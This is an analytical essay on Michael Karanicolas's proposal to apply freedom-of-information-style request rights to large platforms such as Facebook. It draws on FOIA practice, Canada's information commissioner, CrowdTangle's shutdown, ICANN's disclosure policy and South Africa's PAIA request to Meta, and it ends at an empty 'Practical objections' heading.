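# Michael Karanicolas's "A FOIA for Facebook" and transparency duties for online platforms

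## Freedom of information law and what platforms disclose voluntarily

*A FOIA for Facebook* (2021), by the legal scholar Michael Karanicolas, argues that large online platforms should open their records to the public under rules borrowed from freedom of information law. Such laws let anyone request records from a public body, which must release them unless a listed exception applies. Under the proposal, a platform's data would be "open by default", the platform would process requests from the public, and a quasi-independent board would oversee its decisions. Karanicolas knew such laws from practice. He spent ten years as a human rights advocate, mostly with the Centre for Law and Democracy in Halifax, Canada, according to the Schulich School of Law's *Michael Karanicolas Joins Schulich Law as James S. Palmer Chair* (2025).

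Sweden passed the first freedom of information law in 1766, on a proposal from the clergyman and parliamentarian Anders Chydenius. The United States followed with the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), which covers federal agencies. *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society* (2020), a survey chapter on openness in government and business, reports that legislatures in more than ninety countries later copied FOIA's main mechanism, the citizen's request for documents. The Centre for Law and Democracy scores freedom of information laws, also called right to information laws, in its RTI Rating, which counted 142 of them as of May 2026, according to CIJ Malaysia's *Malaysia Freedom of Information (FOI) Bill* (2026).

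### How a request works

A FOIA request begins with a letter, email or web form to the agency that probably holds the records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Basics for New Federal Employees*, any individual, corporation or other organisation can send one, regardless of citizenship. The request only has to be in writing and reasonably describe the records. It can cover paper files, emails, audio, video and other electronic records.

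Freedom of information law gives access only to records that already exist. An agency does not have to create a new document, analyse data or answer a question. A person who wants to know why an agency made a decision therefore has to work out which memo or email is likely to contain the reason and ask for that document.

The agency then searches, reviews what it finds and decides what to release. It typically has 20 working days to do this, but agencies generally take much longer, and large requests frequently take months or years, according to FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics*. Fees are usually small for an ordinary requester because the first two hours of searching and the first 100 pages of copies are normally free. An agency can waive the rest if disclosure would add significantly to public understanding of government and would not mainly serve a commercial interest.

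FOIA's nine exemptions protect, among other things, classified national security information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, privileged discussions inside government, personal privacy and law enforcement investigations. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency should black out that part and release the rest, and it has to tell the requester which exemption it relied on.

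How much an agency can withhold under an exception depends on what it must show first. A weak law lets the agency withhold every record of a given type. Stronger laws add a harm test, under which the agency must be able to identify harm that releasing the particular record would cause. Congress added a version of this test to FOIA in 2016. Under what a U.S. Department of Justice guide calls the "foreseeable harm" standard, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

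Some laws also have a public-interest override, which requires a body to disclose information even where release would do harm, if the public interest in disclosure is greater. The United Kingdom's Act applies an override to some of its exemptions. The ICO's *The prejudice test*, guidance from the British information regulator, separates "absolute" exemptions, which apply without any weighing of interests, from "qualified" ones, which require it. The ICO's *The public interest test* lists factors to weigh, including how likely and how severe the harm is, how old the information is, how far it would help public understanding and whether similar information is already public. FOIA has no general override. For a private company the difference could be large, because a trade-secrets exception with no override might cover much of what outsiders most want to know about how a platform ranks and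 removes posts.

### Who can overrule a refusal

In the United States, someone whose request is refused first appeals to a more senior authority within the same agency. The appeal is free. The Office of Government Information Services, part of the National Archives, offers mediation and reviews how well agencies comply, but it cannot order them to release records. After that, the requester has to sue in federal court, which takes more money and patience than most people have.

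In many other countries, people who are refused records can appeal to an independent information commission before going to court. These commissions also promote openness. Canada's is one of the stronger ones. Under the *Access to Information Act* (1985), the Information Commissioner can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath, enter government premises and read the disputed records. Since a 2019 amendment, the Commissioner can also order an institution to disclose a record or reconsider its refusal. If the record may contain a company's trade secrets, the Commissioner must first make every reasonable effort to notify the company, which then has 20 days to object.

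An institution that disagrees with an order has 30 business days to apply to the Federal Court, which the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada says is the only alternative to complying under the Act. A Canadian government body must therefore go to court to keep withholding a record that the Commissioner has ordered released, whereas in the United States the requester must go to court to get a withheld record.

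Orders can deal with basic obstruction. In one case, the institution BDC refused even to process a request, claiming that the requester had not confirmed a right of access. The Information Commissioner of Canada ordered it to accept the request and to cite a specific legal ground for any later refusal. But the power to issue orders seems to have much of its effect without being used. In testimony to members of parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the Commissioner said she had intended to issue an order only twice up to then, and that "Just knowing that we can do it is a big advantage." The Commissioner valued the power to publish reports even more, since published decisions guide later requesters and institutions. Karanicolas's proposed "Facebook Transparency Board" would have a similar role, "analogous to an information commission".

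### What platforms published by choice

By 2021 the large platforms were voluntarily disclosing a fair amount. The oldest form of disclosure was the transparency report, which periodically gave figures on removals and government demands. Google issued the first in 2010, followed by Twitter in 2012 and Facebook in 2013. These early reports mostly covered requests from governments and copyright holders. The companies did not publish figures on how they enforced their own rules until 2018, when Facebook also published a detailed version of its rules, the Community Standards. Someone had already leaked the training documents for Facebook's moderators to the *Guardian*.

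Facebook's May 2019 report illustrates what such figures leave out. *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society* recounts that Facebook removed 19.4 million pieces of content under its rules on nudity and sexual activity from January to March 2019. Users appealed 2.1 million of those removals, and Facebook reversed 453,000 of them, a little over a fifth. Nobody appealed the other 17.3 million. If Facebook was wrong about those equally often, another 3.7 million were mistakes. If people appealed mainly when they had a good case, the number is far lower. The appeal figures don't show which is true, and Facebook decided the appeals itself. The totals also don't explain why the company restored about half of the appealed removals for terrorist propaganda but only about 3% of those for child nudity and sexual exploitation.

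Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had made a similar complaint about the 2018 edition. She thought it dealt well with content that broke the rules but failed to address how moderators and automated systems get the rules wrong. The appeal figures added in 2019 partly addressed her complaint, but Facebook chose which figures to add. Under a freedom of information rule, an outsider could have asked for the company's internal audits of moderation accuracy by language, for example, though only if Facebook had done such audits and kept the results.

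Advertising libraries were a second kind of disclosure, created in response to the discovery that Russian operatives had bought Facebook advertisements aimed at American voters before the 2016 election. In 2018 Facebook, Twitter and Google each opened a searchable public record of political advertisements, and Twitter's also included the amount spent and how the advertisements were targeted. Reporters found these libraries useful. In June 2024 ABC News in Australia found five Facebook pages, run from Nigeria, spreading Russian talking points and support for the Reform UK party ahead of the British general election. Facebook's library showed that the pages had aimed advertisements at British men over 65 and paid in Nigerian currency. Meta, which owns Facebook, shut the pages down on 1 July.

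That case comes from Shiffman and Silverman (2025), in *The Case for Transparency*, a collection of research that led to some identifiable change. Many of its examples depended on a third channel, the application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's software collect posts from a platform in bulk. Ray Serrato of Democracy Reporting International used Facebook's API to examine about 15,000 posts by supporters of a hardline nationalist group in Myanmar between June 2016 and August 2017, and found a 200% increase in interactions with posts in an anti-Rohingya group. Facebook later accepted that it had failed to deal with hate speech in the country. Researchers used Twitter's API to find networks of fake accounts supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Yoel Roth, the company's former head of trust and safety, credited outside research with helping it to act. Shiffman and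 Silverman picked their cases to make an argument, and Silverman used to run one of the tools involved. They also concede that it is difficult to tie one piece of research to one outcome. Even so, outsiders clearly found things that the platforms had missed or had not made public.

Facebook also paid for a form of outside review by its Oversight Board, which began work in autumn 2020. The board decides whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts, and recommends changes to policy. By May 2021 it had selected 13 cases and issued over 40 recommendations. Facebook reported that it had answered all the recommendations within 30 days and committed to act on a majority. Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation, thought it had great potential to give users a right to procedure in content moderation. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point*,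 however, raises the possibility that the board is "pre-emptive self-regulation", which holds back a regulatory framework for platforms as a whole. The board does not hear appeals from journalists or researchers whom Facebook has refused a document.

### The withdrawal of access

The best-known research tool of the period was CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016. It tracked how posts by public pages and accounts performed on Facebook and Instagram. Bode (2024) recalls in *The Death of CrowdTangle* that the BBC, Agence France-Presse and BuzzFeed used it to follow misinformation. In 2020 Facebook offered it to election officials in every US state, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Grave step backwards': Meta shuts monitoring tool in election year*.

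Meta wound down CrowdTangle slowly, breaking up the team behind it in 2021 and later closing it to new users. On 14 March 2024, Meta announced that it would shut the tool down. In an open letter signed by dozens of watchdog groups and researchers, the Mozilla Foundation asked Meta to keep it running until at least January 2025, after the US presidential election. Outside the European Union, the signatories could only try to persuade Meta. The company closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024.

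Meta told users in a notice on the CrowdTangle help site that closing the tool would let it concentrate on a new one, the Meta Content Library, designed to satisfy new regulatory requirements and the company's privacy and security standards. Nieman Lab noted that Meta had also argued for years that CrowdTangle data could be incomplete or misleading. That argument has some merit, because CrowdTangle counted likes, comments, shares and reactions, and a post that provokes many reactions is not necessarily seen by many people. Critics suspected that the company disliked the stories, an accusation Engadget made in the headline of *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*. The public evidence does not establish why Meta closed CrowdTangle.

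Tens of thousands of people had been able to use CrowdTangle, but Engadget reported that Meta had let only "several hundred" researchers into its replacement, the Content Library. Applicants must be affiliated with a university or with a non-profit body that has research as a core activity, which excludes most journalists. Faust and Arnaudo (2025) explain in *The World's Growing Information Black Box* that applicants must also submit a research question in advance and get approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that universities have but most civil society groups lack. According to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the library "a very good-faith effort", and the company maintains that it is more comprehensive than CrowdTangle. That may well be true for approved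 academics. But a civic technology group in Iraq told Faust and Arnaudo that ten of its staff had used CrowdTangle and that Meta had approved one of them for the library.

Platforms other than Meta have also restricted researchers' access. Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its API in 2023 and began charging prices that small organisations cannot afford. Faust and Arnaudo surveyed an international network of fact-checkers, activists and researchers, and 28 members responded. Of these, 75% had found research on platforms harder, and over 85% named X among the platforms whose changes had hurt their work. The sample was small and made up of the people with most to lose. TikTok runs a research API but accepts applications only from researchers in the United States and Europe.

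## The argument that platforms owe the public what governments owe

In the abstract of his article, Karanicolas builds his case in five steps:

1. Nobody can hold a platform to account without accurate information about how it works.
2. The platforms' own idea of transparency reflects "a natural drive to manage public perceptions".
3. Different groups want very different information, so a report that suits one will not suit the rest.
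4. Platforms have begun to take responsibility for whether the content they host and amplify is true.
5. They should therefore move from self-reporting to a "quasi-governmental standard" of openness.

Most of this argument would support almost any improvement in platforms' reporting. But the comparison with government depends on the claim about truth and falsity, the part that has held up worst since 2021.

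### What accurate information changes

In 2016 Gizmodo reported that former workers on Facebook's Trending Topics, a list of popular news stories, said the company routinely kept out stories from conservative outlets. Thompson (2026) points to a likelier explanation in *The Corporate Case for Platform Transparency*. According to internal guidelines that the *Guardian* obtained, editors had to find at least five mainstream sources for a story before listing it, so a story that only smaller sites covered would not appear. Facebook later removed the editors and the rule. Within three days the list was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

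Even with these guidelines, an editor could have kept a story out because of bias. But if Facebook had published them from the start, critics could have argued about whether five sources was a fair test and which outlets counted as mainstream.

Users still have to guess why a platform stops them from posting. In January 2026, days after a mostly American-owned joint venture took over TikTok's US business, some users briefly could not post and accused the company of censorship in favour of the Trump administration. Oracle, whose founder was one of the investors, blamed an outage at one of its data centres. Thompson treats the episode as public confusion, and it probably was, but users had only Oracle's word that an outage was the cause.

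Leone de Castris, in a thesis on calls for platform transparency, argues that indiscriminate disclosure does not necessarily help people make better choices or hold anyone to account, and that transparency has to be targeted. This is a fair objection to publishing everything by default, but it is weaker against a request system, because people who file requests choose what information to ask for and usually have a use for it.

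It is also not obvious that the information should go to the public rather than to regulators. Brookings' *Tech cannot be governed without access to its data* argues that government agencies should have access because nobody can govern algorithms with anecdotes. A regulator with full access could discipline a company without the public seeing any of the information. The best reason not to leave oversight to regulators alone is that governments themselves pressure platforms, and an agency is poorly placed to be the only monitor of dealings in which its own government takes part. Thompson mentions the Biden administration's practice of flagging accounts to platforms for possible violations of their rules.

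### What companies leave out

When the article came out on 28 November 2021, there was unusually good evidence that platforms manage what outsiders learn. Weeks earlier, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had made internal documents public. *Facebook has research to reform itself, but won't* (Persily, 2021) listed some of what they showed. Facebook knew that Instagram was making girls' body-image problems worse, and its investigators knew that a Mexican drug cartel was recruiting hit men on the platform. The company had also misled its own Oversight Board about a separate appeals process for a large number of influential users.

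Facebook's deception of the board matters most here, because the company had set up the board as a check on itself. Alan Rusbridger, a board member, said in May 2021 that the board had asked the company 46 questions about its suspension of Donald Trump's account. Facebook left seven unanswered and gave inadequate answers to about two more.

Twitter's disclosures under Elon Musk were selective in a different way. Musk gave internal records, the "Twitter Files", to a few journalists and presented this as bold transparency, while dismantling much of the company's moderation staff and systems. Companies have also obstructed independent research. An essay from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022) lists ProPublica, the Markup, New York University and AlgorithmWatch among those whose transparency research Facebook had blocked.

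The claim about self-reporting looks right, at least as a tendency. But every large company wants to look good, and that desire does not make it resemble a government. It is a reason for someone else to decide what the company discloses. A law that prescribed the contents of an audited yearly report would also do that, without letting the public request information.

### Whether one good report would be enough

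Karanicolas answers that people want different things from transparency. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* makes the same observation about policymakers, researchers, journalists and the public. An advertiser might want to know how Facebook counts views, while a parent might want to know what it recommends to a thirteen-year-old.

Keller (2022), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, made a more practical version of this point to a US Senate subcommittee. Keller, a legal academic at Stanford who once worked on Google's transparency reports, said that people learn little when they ask for the wrong data, and that it is hard to know in advance which data to ask for.

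Others think better preparation could solve much of this. Lai, Shiffman and Wanless (2023), in *Operational Reporting By Online Services*, propose that researchers, policymakers and civil society groups first agree among themselves on what information would help most, then settle on a framework that platforms can follow. Thompson would have platforms publish aggregate figures on the type of content they flagged, how they detected it and what restriction they applied. The figures would also separate actions taken under a company's own rules from those taken in response to a law or government request.

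Such reports have an advantage over requests because they let readers compare one company with another and one year with the next. Answers to individual requests come in whatever form the company keeps its records.

A standard report would probably not have covered a separate appeals process that outsiders didn't know about. A request might not have uncovered it either, since requesters have to describe the records they want. But someone who suspected favouritism could have asked for all internal rules on high-profile accounts, which might have revealed it. The variety of people's questions therefore seems a good reason to add requests to standard reports, but a weak reason to replace the reports.

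### Whether judging truth is a public function

By 2021 Facebook was paying outside organisations to check facts, and the large platforms were removing claims about Covid-19 that they considered false. Karanicolas argues that taking on this responsibility for truth or falsity justifies a change in what platforms owe the public.

One difficulty with this argument is that private bodies such as newspapers and encyclopaedias have always judged what is true, yet few people conclude that they should answer freedom of information requests.

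Another objection is that democratic governments mostly try not to judge the truth of political speech, except in limited settings such as trials for fraud or perjury. Ellen Weintraub of the US Federal Election Commission told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that it is "dangerous when government takes on that responsibility". If she is right, a platform that rules on truth is doing something a government should avoid, so it is odd to say that the platform has taken over a government's job.

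Karanicolas could reply that a newspaper vouches for what it prints, whereas a platform judges what other people say. It writes general rules, applies them to billions of people who had no vote on them, and punishes those who break them. The rules also leave a good deal to discretion. At a 2018 panel that Thompson describes, a small group of content moderation professionals applied the same guidelines to eight invented cases and did not agree unanimously on any of them. An outsider could not have predicted the decisions in those cases from reading the rules.

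This reply is persuasive, but it changes the argument. Making and enforcing rules does look like governing, but no more so when the rules concern truth than when they concern nudity or spam.

### Meta's retreat from fact-checking

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking programme with notes that users write and rate, starting in the United States. It also planned to drop some of the automated filters it used against misinformation. "Fact-checkers have just been too politically biased," Mark Zuckerberg said in a video quoted in The Washington Post's *We need a Freedom of Information Act for Big Tech* (2025).

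Read literally, Karanicolas's argument implies that Meta owed the American public less openness after this announcement than before it. A platform that had never checked anything would owe even less. A company could then reduce its duty to explain itself by taking less care, which is the wrong incentive.

Meta arguably did not stop judging content entirely, because it still designs the system that decides which user notes appear. But its fact-checking programme may have been too small to support much of the argument in the first place. Thompson cites a five-day study from 2020 that found only 70 fact checks, and a count of 302 by Facebook's US partners in January of that year. These counts understate the programme's reach if Facebook applied one verdict to many copies of a post. Thompson adds that Meta reveals so little about how it applies its rules that the rollback may have changed nothing.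 On the literal reading, outsiders would therefore need Meta's records to work out whether Meta still had a duty to release them.

Meanwhile, Meta continued to enforce its other rules. Between April and June 2025 it removed 21 million posts for nudity and sexual content, detecting 97% of them automatically. It later restored 1.88 million posts, only 879,000 of them after a user appealed. The case for Meta explaining mistaken removals is as strong as it was before January 2025.

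The argument can also be read more gently, as an appeal to the companies themselves. The university record of the article lists "Corporate Social Responsibility" among its keywords, and Karanicolas offers existing private disclosure policies as a model "for the platforms to follow". One such policy is that of ICANN, the private non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, which answers public requests for documents. Karanicolas served on the executive committee of a group representing non-commercial users there, according to CircleID's *Michael Karanicolas*. On this reading, a company that claims to look after the truth on the public's behalf should accept the openness that goes with the claim. But Meta could then consistently give up both the claim and the openness, so the duty would be of little use to someone asking it for a document.

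### Power as the ground instead

The Washington Post essay draws nearly the opposite lesson from the announcement. It argues that with one speech Zuckerberg changed what billions of people would see, showing how little anyone can check the company's influence. The Sun-Gazette editorial *What other newspapers are saying social media giants owe world more transparency* (2025) likewise found the need for transparency more evident after the announcement. Its main concern was how platforms distribute content, which Meta controls whether or not it checks facts.

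Persily (2022) told the Senate subcommittee that the platforms had "lost their right to secrecy" because Facebook and Google know nearly everything about the public, while the public knows "next to nothing about them". He did not mention any responsibility for truth. He also rejected the popular description of platforms as a global public square, because they are built to favour some kinds of communication over others.

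This seems a sounder foundation, since it remains even if a platform ends its fact-checking programme. But banks, insurers and supermarket chains also have power and know a lot about their customers, so the argument needs a limit. The most plausible one is to apply it only to companies that control what a large part of the public reads and sees, which would exclude supermarkets.

Harper (2022), of the American Enterprise Institute, objected at the same hearing that general transparency mandates have little precedent in US law. The Washington Post essay mentions one partial precedent, the requirement that publicly traded companies report financial and operating information to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But that requirement exists mainly to protect investors and is far narrower than FOIA. Harper is right about American law, but the lack of precedent does not show that a broader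 duty would be wrong.

Platforms' power also doesn't determine who should get access. Persily supported a bill that would open platform data to approved researchers, and one can accept all his claims about power without giving the general public a right to request information. To justify public requests, Karanicolas has to rely on his other claims, that companies shape what they report and that nobody can list every useful question in advance. Those claims are enough to make requests worth considering, and neither depends on fact-checking.

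### Other routes to a similar conclusion

In *Keeping the New Governors Accountable*, published two years before Karanicolas's paper, Baranetsky (2019) argued that American courts should extend the public's constitutional right of access to cover technology companies. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, already gives the public a presumptive right to attend many court proceedings and read their records. This right rests on the theory that citizens are sovereign and cannot judge their government without information. Baranetsky would apply it to companies that carry out, influence or control government functions.

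Most of her examples come from outside social media. Three hundred California cities used Palantir software that supposedly predicts crime. Judges relied on privately made algorithms to decide bail and sentences, and ProPublica found that one of these, COMPAS, wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals twice as often as others. In such cases the company is practically part of the government, because it supplies part of a decision that the state then enforces.

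The legal obstacles are considerable, and Baranetsky acknowledges some of them. When deciding whether to extend the right, courts ask whether the place and process have historically been open to the press and public, and whether public access plays a significant positive role in how the process works. She has a good answer on the benefits of access, but concedes that no precedent extends the right directly to institutions outside government.

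She also has to show that the companies are state actors, meaning private parties that the Constitution binds as if they were the government. She relies partly on *Marsh v. Alabama*, a Supreme Court case about a company-owned town, and compares such towns with Facebook's plans for a campus with 1,500 homes, shops and a hotel. She also cites the Court's comparison of social media sites to modern parks and streets, though she notes that some courts have refused to treat Facebook as a state actor. In June 2019, two months before she published, the Supreme Court held in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* that merely hosting other people's speech does not make a private company a state actor.

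Baranetsky's theory is therefore strongest for Palantir and weakest for Facebook's ordinary moderation, which is what Karanicolas most wants to open up. Their arguments overlap on the Oversight Board, whose hearings and records Baranetsky would open to the public because the board imitates a court. She also thought new legislation modelled on FOIA would be appropriate. Such a law would avoid the question of state action.

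In 2017, Roy Peled argued for freedom of media information, which would extend freedom of information to the media. This answers the objection about newspapers, because if media companies in general owe the public some openness, a platform doesn't have to resemble a government to owe it too. But answering requests could be a heavy burden for newspapers. They would need firm protection for their sources and for discussions among their editors, and a hostile politician could file requests as easily as a reader could.

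An opinion piece in Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, argues that companies have a duty to respect human rights, including the right to know. This argument depends less on comparing platforms to governments than Karanicolas's does. It leaves open how much a company must disclose to respect that right, which a request system would have to settle.

### How the article was received

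Karanicolas's article appears to have drawn few direct responses. The blogger Sabrina Pacifici posted about it on 9 December 2021, and a post on another blog, *Why is everyone learning How to Make Gravy today* (2021), reprinted the abstract without comment. Meta has not set up a Facebook Transparency Board.

Similar proposals are easier to find, but their similarity is poor evidence that Karanicolas influenced them. The Washington Post essay, which Harvard's Shorenstein Center has republished, calls for "a FOIA-like system for Big Tech" and does not mention him. It starts from the history of the 1966 Act and the shift of important data from governments to companies. Thompson recommends changes to a Senate bill on platform data.

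The Washington Post's version also differs from Karanicolas's in substance. Companies would have to publish some records without a request, including those that people often ask for. There is no board or information commission, so if a company failed to comply with a request, the requester would have to go to court, as FOIA requesters do after an internal appeal. Requests would have to fit "predefined public-interest categories", which might keep out frivolous ones but would require someone to decide in advance which questions matter. Karanicolas wanted a request system largely because different people have different questions.

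## The proposed request system and its closest real tests

In his abstract, Karanicolas outlines a system of openness by default, public requests and a Facebook Transparency Board. He does not list the exceptions there, set a deadline, or say who would appoint the board and pay for it.

The best guide to the missing detail is a report that Karanicolas had helped to lead three years earlier, on the ICANN disclosure policy he recommends to platforms as a model. ICANN's *Annex 8.1* (2018) sets out the findings of a subgroup on transparency, part of a wider review of the organisation's accountability. ICANN lists Karanicolas and Chris Wilson as the subgroup's co-rapporteurs, and Karanicolas (2016) circulated the first draft in *WS2 Transparency Subgroup First Draft Doc*. The subgroup had 36 active participants, so the recommendations are not simply his own views, but they show what he and his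 colleagues thought a private body should borrow from freedom of information law.

### The parts of the design

The subgroup wanted a right of access to everything an organisation holds or controls, including material others produce for it. Applied to Facebook, that right would cover moderation manuals, internal research, correspondence with governments, and the records of outside firms that moderate posts for the company.

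Karanicolas does not mention proactive disclosure in the abstract, though the board's role as a "broader champion of organizational transparency" could include it. The subgroup asked ICANN to publish a list of the categories of information it holds, marking each as published, available on request or confidential. A similar list for platforms would help outsiders, who often don't know which records exist. The subgroup also wanted ICANN to publish its contracts wherever possible.

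The subgroup recommended that a named employee or team handle requests, with a duty to help people who cannot identify the right document. ICANN would have 30 days to answer and could take at most 30 more. FOIA never requires an agency to create a record, but the subgroup thought staff might sometimes compile a new document from existing information, if this did not take an unreasonable amount of time. Much of a platform's information is in databases, so this could matter more than any other procedural rule. For example, Facebook may have no document giving its rate of mistaken removals in Amharic, but an analyst there could perhaps produce one in an afternoon.

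The subgroup would allow an organisation to withhold information only to protect a clearly defined, legitimate interest, such as privacy or security. Every exception would also include a harm test and a public-interest override.

The board is the least developed part of the proposal. The abstract does not specify whether the board could order a release, as Canada's commissioner can, or only recommend one. It also does not specify whether the board could read the disputed records. Without that power, the board would have to rely on the company's description of them, which is a practical worry because Facebook misled its Oversight Board. Funding is easier to arrange. Facebook pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, and a second trust could pay for the new board, though the company would still decide whether to replenish it.

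In the abstract, Karanicolas seems to favour voluntary adoption by platforms over legislation. He mentions no statute, and his model is a policy that ICANN adopted for itself. In the essay that the Shorenstein Center republished, by contrast, the framework would require companies to disclose information. Under a voluntary scheme, the company would decide what powers the board had and could presumably take them back.

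### A request for an election risk assessment

Suppose that two months before a national election, a journalist asks Facebook for its internal assessments of the risks to that election on its platform. Staff find a long assessment, proposed countermeasures that executives have not yet approved, and some emails with the country's electoral commission.

Facebook could invoke several exceptions:

- It could cite security for the passages on how it detects networks of fake accounts, because the people running them would read the answer too.
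- Privacy would cover the names of junior staff and of any users whom the assessment discusses.
- For the unapproved countermeasures, it could argue that publicity would inhibit frank internal debate.
- It might call its staffing figures commercially sensitive, and it might say that the electoral commission wrote in confidence.

If the journalist appealed, the board would apply the subgroup's tests to each passage. It would probably uphold the refusal to release detection methods, because the harm is specific and easy to describe. It would let Facebook black out the names and release the rest of the page. The countermeasures could stay secret until executives had decided on them, after which the reason for secrecy would mostly disappear.

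The staffing figures are the difficult part. Suppose the assessment records that only two moderators read one of the country's main languages. Publishing that would embarrass Facebook, but embarrassment is not a commercial interest, and voters have a strong claim to know. Facebook could reply that propagandists would use the figure to choose which language to write in. That is a real harm, and a reasonable board could decide either way. I expect many disputes to be like this, because the facts that most deserve publicity will often be useful to hostile actors too.

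Timing may matter more than any of these rulings. If Facebook took its full 60 days, its answer would arrive around the time of the vote, and an appeal would come after the vote.

### How ICANN's policy has worked

Under the policy in force when Karanicolas published his article, ICANN could have refused nearly all of the same request. ICANN (2022) listed twelve grounds for refusal. Some applied only where harm was likely, but others covered whole classes of document, including drafts of any communication, "internal policies and procedures", and anything relating "in any way" to the security and stability of the internet. ICANN could also withhold commercial and financial information that it had not publicly disclosed. The subgroup called this "somewhat circular", since people request information because it isn't public.

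The policy's public-interest override let ICANN release information that fell under an exception if the public interest outweighed the harm. It also let ICANN withhold information that fell under no exception if it thought the harm outweighed the public interest. The subgroup found that national laws almost never contain this second power and wanted ICANN to delete it. The subgroup also objected that ICANN promised to answer only "reasonable" requests, and only "to the extent feasible", and that there was no limit on how long ICANN could extend its own deadline.

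The subgroup made 21 recommendations on the policy. Besides the changes already described, it wanted ICANN to redact documents instead of withholding them entirely and to ask third parties whether they objected to a release. On legal privilege, members argued that because ICANN is the steward of a global public resource, its lawyers should keep less secret than an ordinary company's lawyers, but they could not agree on a way forward with ICANN's legal department.

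ICANN's board accepted the recommendations in November 2019 and approved a revised policy on 21 January 2023, nearly five years after the subgroup reported. The first draft of the revision alarmed some regular users. Domain Incite's *ICANN trying to water down its transparency obligations*, a trade news report, described how the draft removed ICANN's duty to give reasons for a refusal. The draft also added a commercial exception for material whose disclosure "could" harm ICANN's business interests, where the subgroup had proposed "would". A committee representing individual internet users thought this gave ICANN the right to refuse everything. "Could" is a very low bar, but the committee's view seems overstated because the old exceptions for business information had required no harm at all.

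Some of the final changes are clear improvements. The procedure that ICANN (2023) adopted with the revised policy requires it to name the exception it relies on, explain its reasoning and tell the requester how to appeal. ICANN must release redacted documents where it can, and it can extend the deadline only once, by 30 days. The procedure provides for weighing the public interest only as a reason to release a document. ICANN still listed the recommendation on contracts as in progress in October 2023.

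ICANN did not create anything like an information commission. The subgroup had wanted ICANN's ombudsman, who handles complaints of unfair treatment, to promote the policy more actively. It had also wanted either the ombudsman or the complaints officer to review every decision to refuse a request as vexatious and to publish statistics. ICANN received seven public comments on the revision and concluded that they showed no clear support for expanding either office. However, ICANNWiki names five commenters who favoured letting the ombudsman review refusals, although one thought the complaints office might be better suited. ICANN replied that dissatisfied requesters could already complain to the ombudsman, and it added a sentence to the policy saying so.

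A requester can also ask ICANN to reconsider a decision, or start an independent review, in which an outside panel hears the case. A review can take years. The domain seller Namecheap began one in February 2020 over the lack of price caps in three renewed contracts and got a decision in December 2022. According to ICANN's *Minutes* (2023), the panel ruled that Namecheap had challenged one of the contracts too late. It found that ICANN had not acted openly and transparently on the other two, but it made only non-binding recommendations and left Namecheap to pay its own lawyers. A requester who wants an outside ruling on a refused document has to use the same process, although Namecheap's case did not involve one.

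The policy's results look modest. Domain Incite reported in January 2022 that ICANN used the exceptions so often that most requests revealed nothing new. Padmini Baruah of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, found that ICANN had cited the financial interests of third parties in over half of its responses up to 2016. George Sadowsky, commenting on her findings at an ICANN meeting, noted that the organisation's staff had counted differently. Anyone can check both counts because ICANN publishes the requests and its responses, a practice worth copying that would cost a platform almost nothing.

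The policy therefore supports Karanicolas on one point, that a private organisation can run a public request system for more than fifteen years without obvious damage to its work. It is weaker as a model for Facebook because ICANN wrote the exceptions, decides most disputes about them and took years to accept criticism from its own community. Karanicolas knew of these weaknesses, having reviewed the policy and filed a request under it in February 2018. The system he describes for platforms is closer to what his subgroup asked for than to what ICANN had in 2021.

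### South Africa's law and the request to Meta

South Africa's experience shows how a legal duty on companies to answer information requests works in practice. The ICANN subgroup gave 19 examples of countries whose right to information laws extend beyond government, typically to bodies that serve a public purpose. South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA) is broader, covering private businesses generally, whether or not they perform a public function.

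However, it requires a private body to release a record only if the requester needs the record to exercise or protect a right, while someone who asks a public body need not give a reason. In *Clutchco v Davis* (2005), the Supreme Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that the requester must show "a substantial advantage or an element of need", which is more than usefulness but less than strict necessity. The court refused the request of a minority shareholder who wanted a company's accounting records to value his shares. In 2014 the same court ordered the steelmaker ArcelorMittal to give its environmental master plan to a campaign group that relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

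For a platform's election records, a requester might cite the right to vote. The Constitutional Court held in 2018 that voters need information about the private funding of political parties to exercise that right properly. Holding that they also need a social media company's risk assessment would go further, but would not be absurd. A reporter who wants to know how Facebook ranks posts would have more trouble citing a right. Karanicolas's system, in outline, does not require requesters to cite one, and adding that condition would exclude many of the people whose varied questions he wants it to serve.

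On 3 April 2024, eight weeks before South Africa's general election, the Campaign for Free Expression, a local advocacy group, sent Meta a PAIA request. Meta refused on 17 April on jurisdictional grounds. The first dispute was therefore about whether the Act applied to Meta, which delayed the questions about harm and the public interest that a request system is meant to answer.

The matter went to the Information Regulator, which hears complaints under PAIA. The regulator has made a preliminary finding, and a wider inquiry includes Google and X. But the dispute was still unresolved in November 2025, nineteen months after the request. Any records that could have helped voters in May 2024 had long been of little use to them.

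On paper, PAIA has stronger enforcement than FOIA. Until 2021, a person whose request a company refused could only go to court. The regulator can now issue an enforcement notice, and ignoring one is an offence that carries a fine or up to three years in prison. But the regulator must investigate before issuing a notice, and the company can then challenge the notice in court, so a well-funded company can delay for a long time at little risk. A company based abroad can also contest the regulator's authority first.

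Meta's refusal is evidence both for and against Karanicolas's proposal. Under a voluntary scheme, jurisdiction would not be an issue, because the company would have promised to answer requests from anyone. But Meta resisted a request made under a statute, and it has given little sign of wanting to make such a promise.

### Practical objections

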